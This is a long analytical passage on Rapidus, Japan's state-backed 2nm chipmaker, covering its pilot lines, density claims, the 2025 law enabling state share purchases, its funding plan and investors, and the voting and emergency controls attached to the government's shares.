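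Rapidus also wants to use the measurements in chip design. Normally a foundry fixes its design rules and the designer works within them. A foundry with few measurements has to leave wide safety margins in those rules, which make the customer's chip larger or slower. Ishimaru expected single-wafer processing to produce 100 times more data, which Rapidus could use to make its design kit more accurate and to adjust the process to suit a particular chip. The extra data will help only if engineers can tell which of thousands of measurements explains a fault. In August 2025 Rapidus brought in Keysight, an American maker of test equipment, to help with the kit and trace the causes of poor yield, according to Converge Digest's *Rapidus Taps Keysight to Sharpen 2nm PDK and Boost Yield at IIM-1* (2025).

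### Claims about density

In September 2025, reports spread that Rapidus's process, called 2HP, would match TSMC's N2 process in transistor density. The density figures came from a Korean analyst who posts on X as Kurnal, according to Design & Reuse's *Rapidus 2HP 2 nm Node to Match TSMC N2 on Logic Density* (2025).

| Process | Claimed logic density (million transistors per mm²) | Status in September 2025 |
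|---|---|---|
| Rapidus 2HP | 237.31 | Pilot line |
| TSMC N2 | 236.17 | In production |
| Intel 18A | 184.21 | In production |

The two decimal places suggest more precision than such figures can have. Analysts usually calculate density from the dimensions of a few standard circuit blocks, so it is closer to a theoretical maximum than to a count of transistors on a real chip. TrendForce noted in *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025) that the Rapidus and TSMC blocks had the same height and the same spacing between gates. Two processes with the same dimensions will have nearly equal calculated densities, whatever their yields. In *2nm Leaked Logic Density Comparison from X (Rapidus TSMC, Intel Samsung)*, Nenni asked members of an industry forum whether the figures were accurate, and pointed out that TSMC's and Intel's processes were already in production, while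 Rapidus's was planned for 2027.

Even if the figures are right, they don't show which chips would be faster. Speed also depends on how much current the transistors carry, how much they leak and how well the wiring delivers power. Intel's 18A supplies power from the back of the chip. The technology site Wccftech attributed part of Intel's lower density to this design in *Rapidus 2nm 2HP process will compete with TSMC N2 in transistor density*, and said Intel cared more about performance per watt.

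Intel has since shown that a process can improve without becoming denser. Its 18A-P process is compatible with designs made for 18A and runs 9 percent faster at the same power, according to the VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026). Intel achieved this by adding new types of transistor, reducing transistor variation and improving the flow of heat out of the chip.

TSMC has published a fuller set of figures for N2, its 2nm process. Compared with its 3nm process, N2 runs 15 percent faster or uses 30 percent less power, and it fits at least 15 percent more circuitry into the same area. It also holds about 38 million bits of SRAM per square millimetre. A customer choosing between foundries would want the same figures from Rapidus, along with its yield and price.

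### The early design kit

Rapidus had promised its first customers a design kit by March 2026. It released one for early evaluation in December 2025, according to METI, the same month its permanent staff passed 1,000.

A chip designer can use such a kit to lay out trial circuits and estimate their size, speed and power use. These estimates are enough to decide whether Rapidus is worth considering, and designers' feedback gives the foundry's engineers early problems to fix. The kit isn't a safe basis for a finished product while the process is still changing. In 2026, Rapidus was still running the tests that supply the data for its kits, according to Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*. METI did not say how many companies had received the early kit or what they thought of it. The production kits were due by March 2027, but the one for AI chips is now late.

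Rapidus also planned to supply design software that uses AI. One tool, Raads Generator, turns a written specification into code that describes the circuit, according to Design & Reuse's *Rapidus unveils new AI design tools for advanced semiconductor manufacturing* (2025). Ishimaru aimed to cut design time by more than half. This could help small companies with few chip designers, but the software can only be as accurate as the kit it relies on.

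### The packaging line

Rapidus built a second pilot line, for packaging, in a Chitose plant owned by the electronics company Seiko Epson. It began installing equipment there in April 2025, according to a company announcement on Design & Reuse. The line makes interposers, thin layers of wiring that connect several chips inside one package.

Rapidus made a prototype interposer layer on a square panel 600 mm wide, which it called an industry first. The panel has about five times the area of a round 300 mm wafer, but it holds 36 interposers measuring 100 mm on each side, compared with four on the wafer, because square pieces fit it better. The prototype shows that Rapidus can form the wiring on a large panel, but not that the panel stays flat enough or the wiring is accurate enough for mass production.

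Rapidus is also developing tests to find faulty chips before it packages them, according to Semiconductor Digest. If 90 percent of chips work and each package contains four untested chips, about 66 percent of packages will have four good ones. In the others, one bad chip could waste up to three good chips and the interposer.

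## 2025: the law and the business plan behind the share purchase

While Rapidus was building its pilot line, the government was working out how to pay for the factory that would follow. In 2025 parliament changed the law to let the state buy shares in a maker of next-generation chips. METI then invited applications. Rapidus was the only applicant, and METI selected it in November based on its plan to invest more than 7 trillion yen.

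### Why research funding could not pay for mass production

NEDO pays Rapidus under contract to develop a chipmaking process, and owns the machines and buildings bought with the money. METI plans to end these contracts in fiscal 2027, when production is due to start. Rapidus will then need its own equipment and enough cash to run the factory until customers pay.

A private company would normally raise that money from investors and banks. Members of METI's panel on next-generation chips accepted this in principle in December 2024, according to its summary of the meeting. But they thought private money alone was unrealistic, because the sums were so large and Rapidus would have to pay for machines long before it had much income. They also said a chipmaker in this position needed a stronger balance sheet, which was a reason for the state to buy shares.

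Share capital matters to banks because shareholders lose their money first. Suppose a company buys machines for 300 billion yen, using 100 billion from shareholders and 200 billion from a bank. If the machines turn out to be worth only 220 billion, the shareholders lose 80 billion and the bank can still recover its loan. If the shareholders had put in only 20 billion and the bank 280 billion, the bank would lose 60 billion. Rapidus hoped to borrow trillions of yen but had 7.3 billion from its founders.

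### What the new law lets the state do

On 7 February 2025 the cabinet approved a bill to amend the Act on Facilitation of Information Processing, according to METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Bill* (2025). The upper house passed it that spring, as Chiang and Li reported in *Japan passes law to buy into Rapidus, boosting control over chip strategy*. The act dates from 1970 and dealt with computing, which is why IPA was given the job of holding shares in Rapidus.

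IPA can now buy shares in the selected company for cash, give it buildings and machines in exchange for shares, and guarantee its loans and bonds. It can also pay part of the company's interest, or lend to it on terms that repay other creditors first. The government halved the tax on registering new share capital, a cut that METI valued at 470 million yen in fiscal 2025.

NEDO gives the machines to IPA free of charge, and IPA then contributes them to Rapidus in exchange for new shares. The state's stake depends on how the machines are valued. If Rapidus's existing shares were worth 500 billion yen in total, machines valued at 500 billion yen would give the state half the company, while the same machines valued at 250 billion yen would give it a third. Under a procedure that METI proposed in June 2026, IPA and Rapidus would each hire an appraiser, another expert would check both valuations,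 and the panel would review the process.

The guarantees were much less settled when METI chose Rapidus. IPA's *情報処理の促進に関する法律第47条第１項第13号及び第15号に係る出資等業務基準* (2025), its rules for this new business, left for later how much of a loan IPA would cover, what fee it would charge, and the upper limit. The rules also require the minister's consent each time IPA decides to invest, guarantee a debt or sell its shares.

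The Rapidus investment is part of a larger programme, through which the government intends to provide more than 10 trillion yen for chips and AI by fiscal 2030, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act for Partially Amending the Act on Facilitation of Information Processing*. About 6 trillion yen would go to subsidies and research contracts, and over 4 trillion to financial support such as share purchases and guarantees. The government can issue special bonds to cover the early costs and repay them mainly from existing government accounts.

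Both houses of parliament attached resolutions to the law. These do not bind the government but are awkward to ignore. The houses wanted private companies to lead the investment in mass production, and asked the government to reconsider its support if expected profits could not repay the investment and loans within a realistic period. The lower house also raised the possibility that public money could make the shares owned by Rapidus's executives more valuable. According to METI's slides on the new law, it recorded a remark by Koike, Rapidus's president, that he would like to use any gains for donations and training.

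### A memory cell as the legal test

METI used a physical test to define which chips qualified for support, because "2nm" is not a measurement and so was unsuitable for a legal text. According to METI's selection notice, a chip must perform computations and contain a circuit of six GAA transistors with an area of 0.0187 square micrometres or less.

METI did not name this circuit in the notice, but the description fits an SRAM cell, the memory circuit that stores one bit. A square of that area would measure about 137 nm on each side, and about 53 million of them would cover a square millimetre. TSMC fits only 38 million bits into a square millimetre of its 2nm process, partly because a real block of memory also needs circuits for reading and writing.

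SRAM cell size is a sensible yardstick because nearly every processor contains SRAM, chipmakers routinely quote the size of their cells, and anyone with a good enough microscope can check it. The test needs to cover both cell size and transistor type. TSMC's 3nm chips fail it because they use fin transistors, but Samsung's 3nm chips already used GAA transistors, so a rule about transistor type alone would not have singled out the 2nm generation.

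Because of this choice, Rapidus's later memory trouble matters legally as well as technically. Engineers can often make an unreliable memory cell work by enlarging its transistors, but if every cell on a chip exceeded 0.0187 square micrometres, the chip would no longer be of the kind METI selected Rapidus to make.

At a panel meeting on 3 June 2025, METI officials proposed limiting the first call for applications to logic chips of 2nm or below. Mori, a panel member from the investment firm Japan Industrial Partners, objected that this would look like a contest with one possible winner, and that outsiders might ask why the government had not called it a Rapidus support bill. An official answered that TSMC was free to apply but probably had no intention of building such a plant in Japan. According to the minutes, the official also said the law used the word "select" instead of "certify", the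 usual term in Japanese support schemes, because "certify" suggests several recipients and the government wanted to concentrate its money on one.

Mori was right about the effect, and I doubt anyone in the room was surprised.

 Only one company applied.

### The selection

The call for applications ran from 3 September to 2 October 2025, according to Rapidus (2025). Rapidus filed its plan on 5 September and filed it again on the last day. On 14 October METI told the panel that no other company had applied. Under the law, METI first checks whether each applicant meets a set of minimum standards, then ranks those that do. Because Rapidus was the only applicant, it needed only to meet the minimum standards.

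On 29 October the minister asked the Industrial Structure Council, the advisory body to which the panel belongs, for its opinion. The reviewers interviewed Rapidus's managers several times and visited its sites. METI also paid the financial advisers Deloitte Tohmatsu, the consultants Arthur D. Little and the law firm Nishimura & Asahi to carry out due diligence, an independent check of a company before an investment. The council recommended Rapidus on 18 November, and METI selected it on 21 November.

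The council judged the plan appropriate under every heading, but some of its comparisons rested on limited information. Because foundries guard their figures for transistor performance and yield, the council compared Rapidus's plans with what it assumed other chipmakers could do. At the June meeting, a METI official had said that no company discloses its true yield.

Patents were another concern. Kurobe, a panel member from a Tokyo public research institute, pointed out in June that established chipmakers usually settle patent claims by licensing their patents to each other. Rapidus had little to trade, so it might have to pay part of its sales in royalties. The council later checked that Rapidus's existing technology licences would continue and found its patent plans reasonable, but it published no estimate of what the licences would cost.

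The council acknowledged that Rapidus did not yet have any assured customers. It reviewed the company's talks with potential customers and its forecasts of prices and volumes, taking into account that Rapidus had never supplied anyone. The council was judging whether the sales plan was plausible, and its judgement is much weaker evidence than an order would have been.

### Seven trillion yen

Rapidus plans to spend just over 4 trillion yen on the 2nm generation, about 2.6 trillion on research and 1.6 trillion on equipment for mass production. It expects to spend at least another 3 trillion yen on the next generation (1.4nm) and related work. Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025) put the total at 7 trillion yen.

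METI published the main sources of money alongside the plan:

| Source | Amount (trillion yen) |
|---|---|
| Research funding up to fiscal 2027 | about 2.6 |
| Shares bought by the state | 0.25 or more |
| Shares bought by private investors | about 1 |
| Private loans, with the help of state guarantees | 2 or more |
| Total | about 5.9 or more |

The research funding includes roughly 300 billion yen for fiscal 2027, the last year of NEDO's contracts. Total research funding nearly equals the planned spending on 2nm research, so the state would pay for almost all of it. Private funding is meant to start with mass production.

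The funding sources in the table fall about 1.3 trillion yen short of the planned spending. Rapidus also intends to use income from sales, and the state may add more, since METI left the details of its support in fiscal 2027 and 2028 open. The machines that IPA is to exchange for shares do not reduce the gap, because they were already paid for from the research budget.

Private investment was also far below the 1 trillion yen target. When METI selected Rapidus, it expected private investors to put in about 130 billion yen by March 2026, or 13 percent of the target. The loans depend on this money too, because banks would want either more share capital in Rapidus or guarantees that move the risk to the state.

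### The official milestones

The council set nine milestones for METI and IPA to follow. The table adds the calendar dates.

| Fiscal year | Calendar dates | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, second half | October 2025 to March 2026 | Early design kit |
| 2026, second half | October 2026 to March 2027 | Production design kit |
| 2027, second half | October 2027 to March 2028 | End of the NEDO project on making chips |
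| 2027, second half | October 2027 to March 2028 | Start of 2nm mass production |
| 2027, second half | October 2027 to March 2028 | End of the NEDO project on packaging |
| 2028, first half | April to September 2028 | Start of mass production in advanced packaging |
| Around 2029 | April 2029 to March 2030 | Positive operating cash flow |
| Around 2031 | April 2031 to March 2032 | Positive free cash flow |
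| Around 2031 | April 2031 to March 2032 | Stock market listing |

Rapidus also aims for an operating profit around fiscal 2030, between the two cash flow targets. The order reflects what each measure deducts. Operating cash flow is the cash left from sales after paying running costs such as wages, materials and electricity. Operating profit also deducts depreciation, the value that machines lose each year, even though it involves no cash payment. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus the cash spent on new equipment.

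For example, a foundry with sales of 500 billion yen and running costs of 400 billion has an operating cash flow of 100 billion. If its machines lose 200 billion in value during the year, its operating profit is minus 100 billion. If it also buys new machines for 300 billion, its free cash flow is minus 200 billion. It can pay its staff, but it still needs outside money to grow.

Rapidus would be in roughly this position around 2029. It plans to bring a new generation into production every two or three years after 2nm, so 1.4nm would follow between late 2029 and early 2031. Most of the spending on 1.4nm would therefore come before 2nm had earned much. A delay to 2nm would postpone income and make it harder to raise money for 1.4nm.

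The dates also fit poorly with the sales strategy. Rapidus planned to sell custom chips for AI data centres first and chips for cars and robots later. But data-centre processors often need advanced packaging, which would start up to a year after chip production began. By December 2026 the company had reversed the order, putting chips for cars and robots first and delaying AI chips.

### Will there be a shortage in 2030?

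Rapidus bases much of its case for finding customers on a forecast that world supply of 2nm chips will fall 10 to 30 percent short of demand in fiscal 2030. The company made this forecast itself in 2025, partly from a survey of chip factories by the industry association SEMI. METI added a note that several other analyses had found a gap of similar size, but it didn't name them, so readers can't check whether they support the forecast.

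Other foundries could close a 10 percent supply shortfall by producing 11 percent more, but a 30 percent shortfall would require them to produce 43 percent more. A widely expected shortage also gives them a good reason to build more capacity.

TSMC and Samsung may already be expanding production. A few days after METI selected Rapidus, news outlets reported that TSMC would build three more 2nm factories in southern Taiwan. These might add 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, according to METI's slides from April 2026. If Samsung finds enough customers, it might make 50,000 wafers a month at its new plant in Taylor, Texas, up from the 20,000 that analysts had expected. Together, the two companies would make 75,000 to 90,000 extra wafers a month.

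If demand in 2030 were 300,000 wafers a month, the highest value marked on the axis of Rapidus's chart, a shortage of 10 to 30 percent would be 30,000 to 90,000 wafers a month. The two expansions could cover most or all of it. This comparison is rough, because Rapidus may have allowed for some of this capacity in its forecast and neither expansion was certain.

Demand has been growing as well. In February 2026 Google's parent company, Alphabet, said it would invest $175 billion to $185 billion that year, largely because of demand for AI computing. METI concluded in spring 2026 that neither demand nor competition had changed enough for Rapidus to need a new plan. That conclusion seems fair, though the forecast was loose enough that a lot could have changed without contradicting it.

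Even a real shortage would not guarantee orders. Indo, a panel member from Tokyo Gas, said in June 2025 that chip buyers generally use two or more suppliers, and that a foundry with no track record could expect to start as the third or fourth choice. Customers would also want engineering support and design tools compatible with their own.

The better argument for demand may be that Rapidus would make its chips outside Taiwan. Nohara, head of METI's information policy bureau, told the same meeting that almost the whole world depended on TSMC's factories in Taiwan for the most advanced chips, and that Rapidus could offer an alternative. A customer worried about a blockade of Taiwan might pay for a second supplier even without a shortage. But it would have to pay to adapt its design to Rapidus's process, and Samsung and Intel offer alternatives too.

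### What happens if the plan goes wrong

The council stress-tested the plan for slow improvement in yield, a late start to mass production, falling chip prices, customers lost to weak demand, and higher costs for equipment, materials and staff. In these cases, Rapidus's total free cash flow over the period would be lower, and the company would need that much more outside funding.

The council expected Rapidus to start production in the late 2020s anyway and eventually to make a profit, if the state and private investors supplied the extra money. This forecast depends mostly on that money, which private investors are least willing to provide when yields are poor and customers are leaving, so the request would probably go to the state. The council mentioned the government's 10 trillion yen programme as one possible source.

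It did not publish the size of the shortfall in any of the cases, but some costs are easy to estimate. At an illustrative interest rate of 2 percent, loans of 2 trillion yen would cost 40 billion yen a year. If customers arrived a year late, Rapidus would have to pay that interest as well as wages, electricity and maintenance while its factory had little to sell.

The panel had argued in June about whether the state would get its money back. Mori warned that a company could become able to support itself without ever repaying the 4 or 5 trillion yen invested in it. Officials answered that the state would seek to recover what it put into shares, including shares received in exchange for machines, but that research money spent on wages and experiments would come back only if the share price rose far enough. Mori then pointed out that chip equipment loses most of its book value in about five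 years, well before the state could sell its shares, and that there was no guarantee the stock market would value Rapidus at more than its ageing machines.

Indo saw old machines as a potential source of profit. Once a foundry has written them off, they no longer add depreciation to its costs, so a full production line with a good yield can become very profitable. TSMC has long earned money from older chip generations this way. To do the same, Rapidus would need customers who kept ordering 2nm chips after newer ones appeared, and Indo openly worried that it might not find them.

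Mori suggested that the state could reduce its risk by asking for regular dividends. Indo objected that a young chipmaker should put its cash into growth. Officials also believed that the more the state protected its own money, the less would be left for private investors, so fewer of them would invest and the state would have to put in more. The officials accepted that considerable risk would remain however they designed the shares.

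Indo also wanted a point at which the government would stop paying if yields failed to rise or the business went badly off course, because losses in the chip industry can grow quickly. The council instead recommended that the government check Rapidus's progress before each payment, and pay only if parliament had approved the budget and the company still needed the support. Without a fixed stopping point, the government has more room for judgement than under Indo's proposal, but stopping is harder because it will have more money at stake at each check than at the one before.

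On 12 December 2025 METI approved a revised plan that added the terms of the state's shares, including limits on its voting rights. The spending figures and dates stayed the same.

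## February to June 2026: how the 250 billion yen was paid and who else invested

On 27 February 2026 the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, announced that Rapidus had received 267.6 billion yen for new shares. IPA paid 100 billion yen of this and 32 companies paid the other 167.6 billion, according to METI's transcript of the press conference. The companies paid about 29 percent more than the roughly 130 billion yen METI had expected in November.

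Rapidus's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, said investors had gradually come to support the company as it explained how its trial transistors were performing. A reporter asked how far up the mountain Rapidus had climbed. Japanese climbers divide a mountain into ten stations, and Koike replied that the company was still at the first station, according to METI's April slides.

METI had put the next 150 billion yen into the fiscal 2026 budget and planned to decide on the payment once parliament had passed the budget. In April METI reported that Rapidus's 2nm research was on schedule and its finances matched the plan. On 5 June Akazawa announced that IPA had paid the money. IPA was the only investor this time. According to METI's transcript, Akazawa praised the enthusiasm and speed of the staff he had met in Hokkaido but gave no figures for yield or orders.

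### Reconciling the totals

Press reports have often confused the government's 250 billion yen investment, paid in two fiscal years, with the 267.6 billion yen that Rapidus raised from public and private investors in the February round. Both figures include IPA's first 100 billion yen, so adding them would count that money twice.

The government paid the 250 billion yen in two parts just over three months apart, one before and one after the new fiscal year began in April. Asia Business Daily's *Japan Semiconductor Consortium Rapidus* incorrectly put the whole amount in one fiscal year. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan’s government and private investors* described a 250 billion yen round from the government and 32 companies, which combines the state's total for both fiscal years with February's list of investors.

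| Payment | Fiscal year | Investor | Amount (billion yen) | Paid-in capital afterwards (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding capital | 2022 | Eight companies | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| February 2026 | 2025 | IPA | 100 | |
| February 2026 | 2025 | 32 companies | 167.6 | 274.95 |
| June 2026 | 2026 | IPA | 150 | 424.95 |

The first three payments add up to 274.9 billion yen, 50 million less than the 274.95 billion given in Rapidus (2026), presumably because of rounding. In June Rapidus (2026) added IPA's 150 billion yen, for a total of 424.95 billion. Paid-in capital is the total shareholders have paid the company for its shares. It doesn't measure how much cash Rapidus has left or what a buyer would pay for the company.

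The state had supplied 36 percent of this capital after the February round and 59 percent after June. Its shares carry only 11.5 percent of the votes, but its golden share also gives it a veto.

Officials also use "invest" for research funding, which adds to the confusion. In November 2025 Akazawa said the government had already invested about 1 trillion yen in Rapidus, although it had not yet bought any shares. In August 2026 METI decided to request a second sum of 150 billion yen for fiscal 2027, according to Jiji Press' *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus*. By October it was planning to invest an additional 400 billion yen over the three years through fiscal 2029, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026).

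### The government's reasons

Akazawa gave his fullest explanation on 25 November 2025, when a reporter asked whether Rapidus could achieve results in proportion to the public money. He said that generative AI would sharply raise demand for chips and that the United States, South Korea and Taiwan were all concentrating on 2nm, so Japan had to enter the market at this turning point. He also described chips as an investment in resilience against crises, according to METI's transcript.

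These are reasons for Japan to want a 2nm factory, but they have little bearing on whether Rapidus can run one profitably. On that point, Akazawa relied on a visit to Chitose, where he went to see a lithography machine worth as much as 50 billion yen and was convinced by the engineers. He acknowledged that earlier chip policies had "various pros and cons" and promised to apply their lessons, without naming any.

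The prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, added a regional reason in a post on X that METI reproduced in its April slides. She wrote that Rapidus was attracting related investment to Hokkaido and could become the centre of an industrial cluster there. METI counted 51 chip-related companies that had decided by February to open offices or other sites in or around Chitose. More than 2,200 people a day were working on construction that month. Those jobs will end when construction finishes, and the new offices will probably last only if Rapidus finds customers.

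In February Akazawa also called the project "a national endeavor that cannot afford to fail". Such language probably helps Rapidus raise money, because investors and banks will expect the state to step in if the company gets into trouble. It also makes stopping the payments harder for a minister, even though the advisory council wanted the government to check before each payment that its support was still justified.

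One government official was much less confident. In *Analysis-Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers*, Okasaka and Nussey (2026) report the official as saying that nobody would know for ten years whether Rapidus had succeeded, and that by then nobody would be able to take responsibility. The official pointed to the Cool Japan Fund, another government-backed investor, which had lost money on its investments.

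### What the money can buy

Jiji Press reported in June that the government's money is for 2nm production equipment and for research on the next generation, 1.4nm. The published plan does not divide the 250 billion yen between the two. Even if Rapidus spent all of it on 2nm equipment, the money would cover about 16 percent of the 1.6 trillion yen planned for that equipment. Rapidus's entire paid-in capital of 424.95 billion yen would cover about 27 percent. At the price Akazawa quoted, 250 billion yen would buy five lithography machines.

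Rapidus aims to start at 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 within the first year of mass production, according to Tom's Hardware. The company will own the equipment it buys with its share capital, unlike the machines bought with research funding.

Rapidus would fall behind if it waited until 2nm was profitable before starting research on 1.4nm, but the 1.4nm work competes for engineers and money with the unfinished 2nm process. Koike said in February that customers might eventually want chips beyond 2nm, but that Rapidus would first meet their immediate needs as quickly as it could.

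### The 32 companies

All eight founders invested again, and 24 companies joined them. The table lists all 32, counting Hokkaido Bank and Hokuriku Bank separately although they belong to the same group. The table's categories are approximate because some companies could be both suppliers and customers.

| Main link to Rapidus | Investors |
|---|---|
| Possible customers and technology partners | Canon, Denso, Fujitsu, Honda, IBM Japan, Kioxia, NEC, NTT, SoftBank, Sony, Toyota |
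| Suppliers of materials, equipment and services | Argo Graphics, Dai Nippon Printing, Fujifilm, Furukawa Electric, Hokkaido Electric Power, JX Advanced Metals, Kyocera, Nagase, Nippon Express, Nohmi Bosai, Seiko Epson, Ushio |
| Banks | Chiba Bank, Development Bank of Japan, Higo Bank, Hokkaido Bank, Hokuriku Bank, Mizuho, MUFG, North Pacific Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui |

Rapidus did not publish how much each company invested. Three weeks before the announcement, Nikkei reported that SoftBank and Sony would invest 21 billion yen each, Fujitsu 20 billion, NTT 10 billion and Toyota 4 billion (Seo, 2026, *Japan’s Rapidus Expands Private Investment to 1.5 Trillion Won*). If they kept to these plans, SoftBank, Sony, Fujitsu and NTT together supplied about 43 percent of the private money. Fujifilm (2026) said it invested 5 billion yen. On these figures, the other 26 private investors contributed an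 average of about 3.3 billion yen each.

The "private" total includes some public money from the state-owned Development Bank of Japan, which had also invested in Elpida. Akazawa described the 32 investors as "mainly" private companies.

The possible customers had different uses in mind. Honda wanted a domestic source of chips for automated driving, according to The Nation's *Honda Motor eyes investment in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). SoftBank has set up a company, Saimemory, to develop fast memory, which it may eventually combine with AI chips made by Rapidus. NTT is developing a communications network that uses light instead of electrical signals, and using the same technology inside chips could save a lot of power. Nikkei thought IBM wanted to help its partner reach stable production and to depend less on TSMC. IBM also needed to protect the reputation of its own technology.

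For suppliers, the factory is a customer. Dai Nippon Printing (DNP) makes photomasks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of a chip. DNP (2026) called EUV masks a key source of growth for its chip business and said it was also developing technology for 1.4nm and beyond. Fujifilm sells light-sensitive film, polishing liquids and cleaners for chipmaking. It expects to improve its materials by working with Rapidus on new processes, and wants to double its chip-materials sales from their fiscal 2024 level to 500 billion yen in fiscal 2030.

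Other suppliers had ties to the plant. TrendForce (2026) reported in January that JX Advanced Metals was considering supplying it with materials. The trading company Nagase was already transporting chip materials there, according to Jiji Press' *Kyocera, Fujifilm, Others Eyeing Investments in Rapidus* (2025). Seiko Epson was housing the packaging line.

The banks' reasons for investing are not well documented, so the explanations here are guesses. A bank that already owns shares may have a better chance of arranging some of the state-guaranteed loans that Rapidus wants. North Pacific Bank and Hokkaido Bank could also gain from new business around Chitose.

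### Commercial confidence or loyalty

Akazawa and Takaichi took the size of the private investment as a sign of high expectations for Rapidus. The company's progress gives this view some support. In September 2024 Rapidus asked its existing shareholders for more money, hoping to raise 100 billion yen from the private sector, according to Jiji Press' *Sony, Others to Make Extra Investments in Rapidus*. Companies hesitated to invest in a firm with no track record, according to Nikkei reporting cited in Asia Business Daily's *This Will Work*. They became more willing after Rapidus showed working transistors in July 2025 and a prototype interposer layer in December.

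The terms of the shares also suggest that investors expected some return. Under METI's plan, IPA and the companies pay the same price per share and have equivalent rights to dividends and to whatever remains if Rapidus closes. The companies therefore got no discount for helping the government, but they bought into a business whose development the state had largely paid for.

The same Nikkei report contains the best evidence that some companies invested out of loyalty. METI officials sat in on Rapidus's negotiations with large companies and helped persuade them. A representative of one investor said that although the company did not necessarily need cutting-edge chips, it had no choice but to cooperate with a national project. When Nagase (2026) announced its investment, the only purpose it gave was to help revive Japan's chip industry.

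The timing does not show whether technical progress or state support persuaded investors, because both increased over the same period. Between the 2024 appeal and the February round, parliament changed the law, and METI selected Rapidus and committed 100 billion yen, any of which could have changed an investor's mind.

Companies such as Sony and Denso also have a business reason to stay on good terms with METI, whatever they think of Rapidus. The ministry hands out most of Japan's chip subsidies, including those for TSMC's Kumamoto venture, in which both are partners.

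The amounts companies planned to invest in 2026 look more like business decisions than those of 2022. In 2022, seven of the founding companies each put in exactly 1 billion yen, as if sharing a duty. In 2026, by Nikkei's figures, Sony planned to invest more than five times as much as Toyota. An appeal to national duty would apply about equally to both, so the gap suggests each considered how useful Rapidus might be to its own business.

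These investments are still weak evidence that Rapidus will sell chips. A materials supplier earns money whenever the factory buys from it, even if most of the chips are faulty. For a large electronics company, a few billion yen may be a reasonable price for the option of a second chip supplier, even if it never uses it. Ordering chips is a much bigger commitment, because it puts the customer's product at risk. An executive at one potential customer told Okasaka and Nussey that the company couldn't move everything from TSMC to Rapidus, because TSMC might not take it back if the move failed.

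Rapidus hopes to raise 1 trillion yen from private investors. The 167.6 billion yen that the 32 companies paid is about a sixth of that, so it still has to raise about 830 billion yen.

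## What control the shares give the government

The state has supplied most of Rapidus's share capital. METI designed the state's shares so that private owners would run the company in ordinary times, but the state could block certain decisions and take over in a crisis.

### Why the state limits its own votes

The council that reviewed Rapidus's plan in November 2025 gave two reasons for the government to limit its control. The chip business changes fast, so managers need to decide quickly, and if the state held many votes, politics and diplomacy might make it harder to win customers and investors. The council did not elaborate, but a foreign chip designer could reasonably hesitate to give its designs to a factory that another country's government controls. Koike said in February 2026 that most of the companies negotiating with Rapidus were foreign.

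The council still wanted the state to have some votes because the investment was so large and the chips matter for national security. It settled on making IPA the largest voter by a narrow margin. METI's conditions for the investment cap IPA's percentage of the votes at one point above the largest private shareholder's, however many shares IPA owns.

IPA's 11.5 percent of the votes implies that the largest private shareholder has about 10.5 percent. Private investors have paid 174.95 billion yen for the other 88.5 percent of the votes. If every share cost the same, IPA's voting shares cost about 22.7 billion yen, which fits the figure of just over 20 billion yen that Asia Business Daily relayed from Nikkei. The largest private holding would have cost about 20.8 billion yen, close to the 21 billion yen that Nikkei expected SoftBank and Sony each to invest.

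IPA spent the remaining 227 billion yen, about 91 percent of its investment, on non-voting shares. The June payment did not increase IPA's ordinary voting power, because no private shareholder's percentage had changed.

The cap moves with the largest private holding. IPA could have 21 percent of the votes if the largest private shareholder had 20 percent, but only 5 percent if the largest had 4 percent.

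IPA can decide a vote with its 11.5 percent when the private owners, who hold the other 88.5 percent, disagree. A simple majority takes more than half the votes, so if everyone votes, IPA chooses the winner unless more than about 56.5 percent of the private votes are on the same side.

Indo, the panel member from Tokyo Gas, had wanted the government to have far more of the votes. According to METI's minutes of the June 2025 meeting, Indo argued for less than 50 percent, so that managers stayed free to act, but close to it, because with a very small percentage the government could not answer to the public for its investment.

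Under IPA's rules, it needs the industry minister's consent each time it uses its rights as a shareholder, and it must in principle respect the company's business judgement. Under criteria in force since 17 February 2026, the minister consents to a vote if it would help achieve the government's chip policy. That test is broad enough to cover almost any vote METI cares about, so in practice METI controls how IPA votes its 11.5 percent.

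### Breaking a deadlock

If the shareholders cannot agree on the election of directors, the issue of new shares, or the changes to the company's articles needed for a stock market listing, IPA can settle the policy on that matter after consulting Rapidus and the private shareholders.

The choice of subjects makes sense for Rapidus. The company can't operate for long without a board or raise more share capital without issuing shares, and its investors expect to be able to sell their shares after a listing around fiscal 2031. It has 32 private companies as shareholders, none of them dominant, so a long disagreement is a real possibility.

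METI's published conditions are vague about how this would work. The council had in mind a proposal that shareholders kept rejecting over a long period, but METI did not specify a number of months or failed votes. It also did not explain what would oblige the private shareholders to vote for the policy IPA had chosen, though the investment contracts presumably cover this.

### Taking over in an emergency

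IPA can convert its non-voting shares into voting shares in three kinds of emergency:

- Serious business problems make it highly likely that Rapidus will soon be unable to pay its debts, or will owe more than it owns, even after the company has tried to improve matters.
- A key executive cannot work for a long time, for example because of illness or an accident.
- Someone discovers that Rapidus has falsified its accounts, broken the law, seriously breached a contract or lied to the government.

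IPA can convert its shares only in an emergency, and only after talks with the company have produced no concrete prospect of improvement. The minister must agree that both conditions are met. The council also wanted IPA to discuss any rescue with the private investors in good faith.

Many of the problems Rapidus is most likely to face would not by themselves allow the government to convert its shares. A delayed manufacturing process, a poor yield or the loss of a large customer would allow conversion only if it threatened the company's solvency. The government cannot take over merely because it has lost confidence in the managers.

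The government partly controls whether the first emergency occurs, however. Rapidus has almost no sales and depends on public money for most of its spending. If the government refused the next payment, it might make insolvency likely, and the managers know this. The government's funding therefore probably gives it more influence than its votes do.

### How much of Rapidus the state could control

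After a conversion, IPA would have votes in proportion to all its shares. If all shares cost the same, its portion of the votes would equal its portion of the paid-in capital, 36.4 percent after February and 58.8 percent after June.

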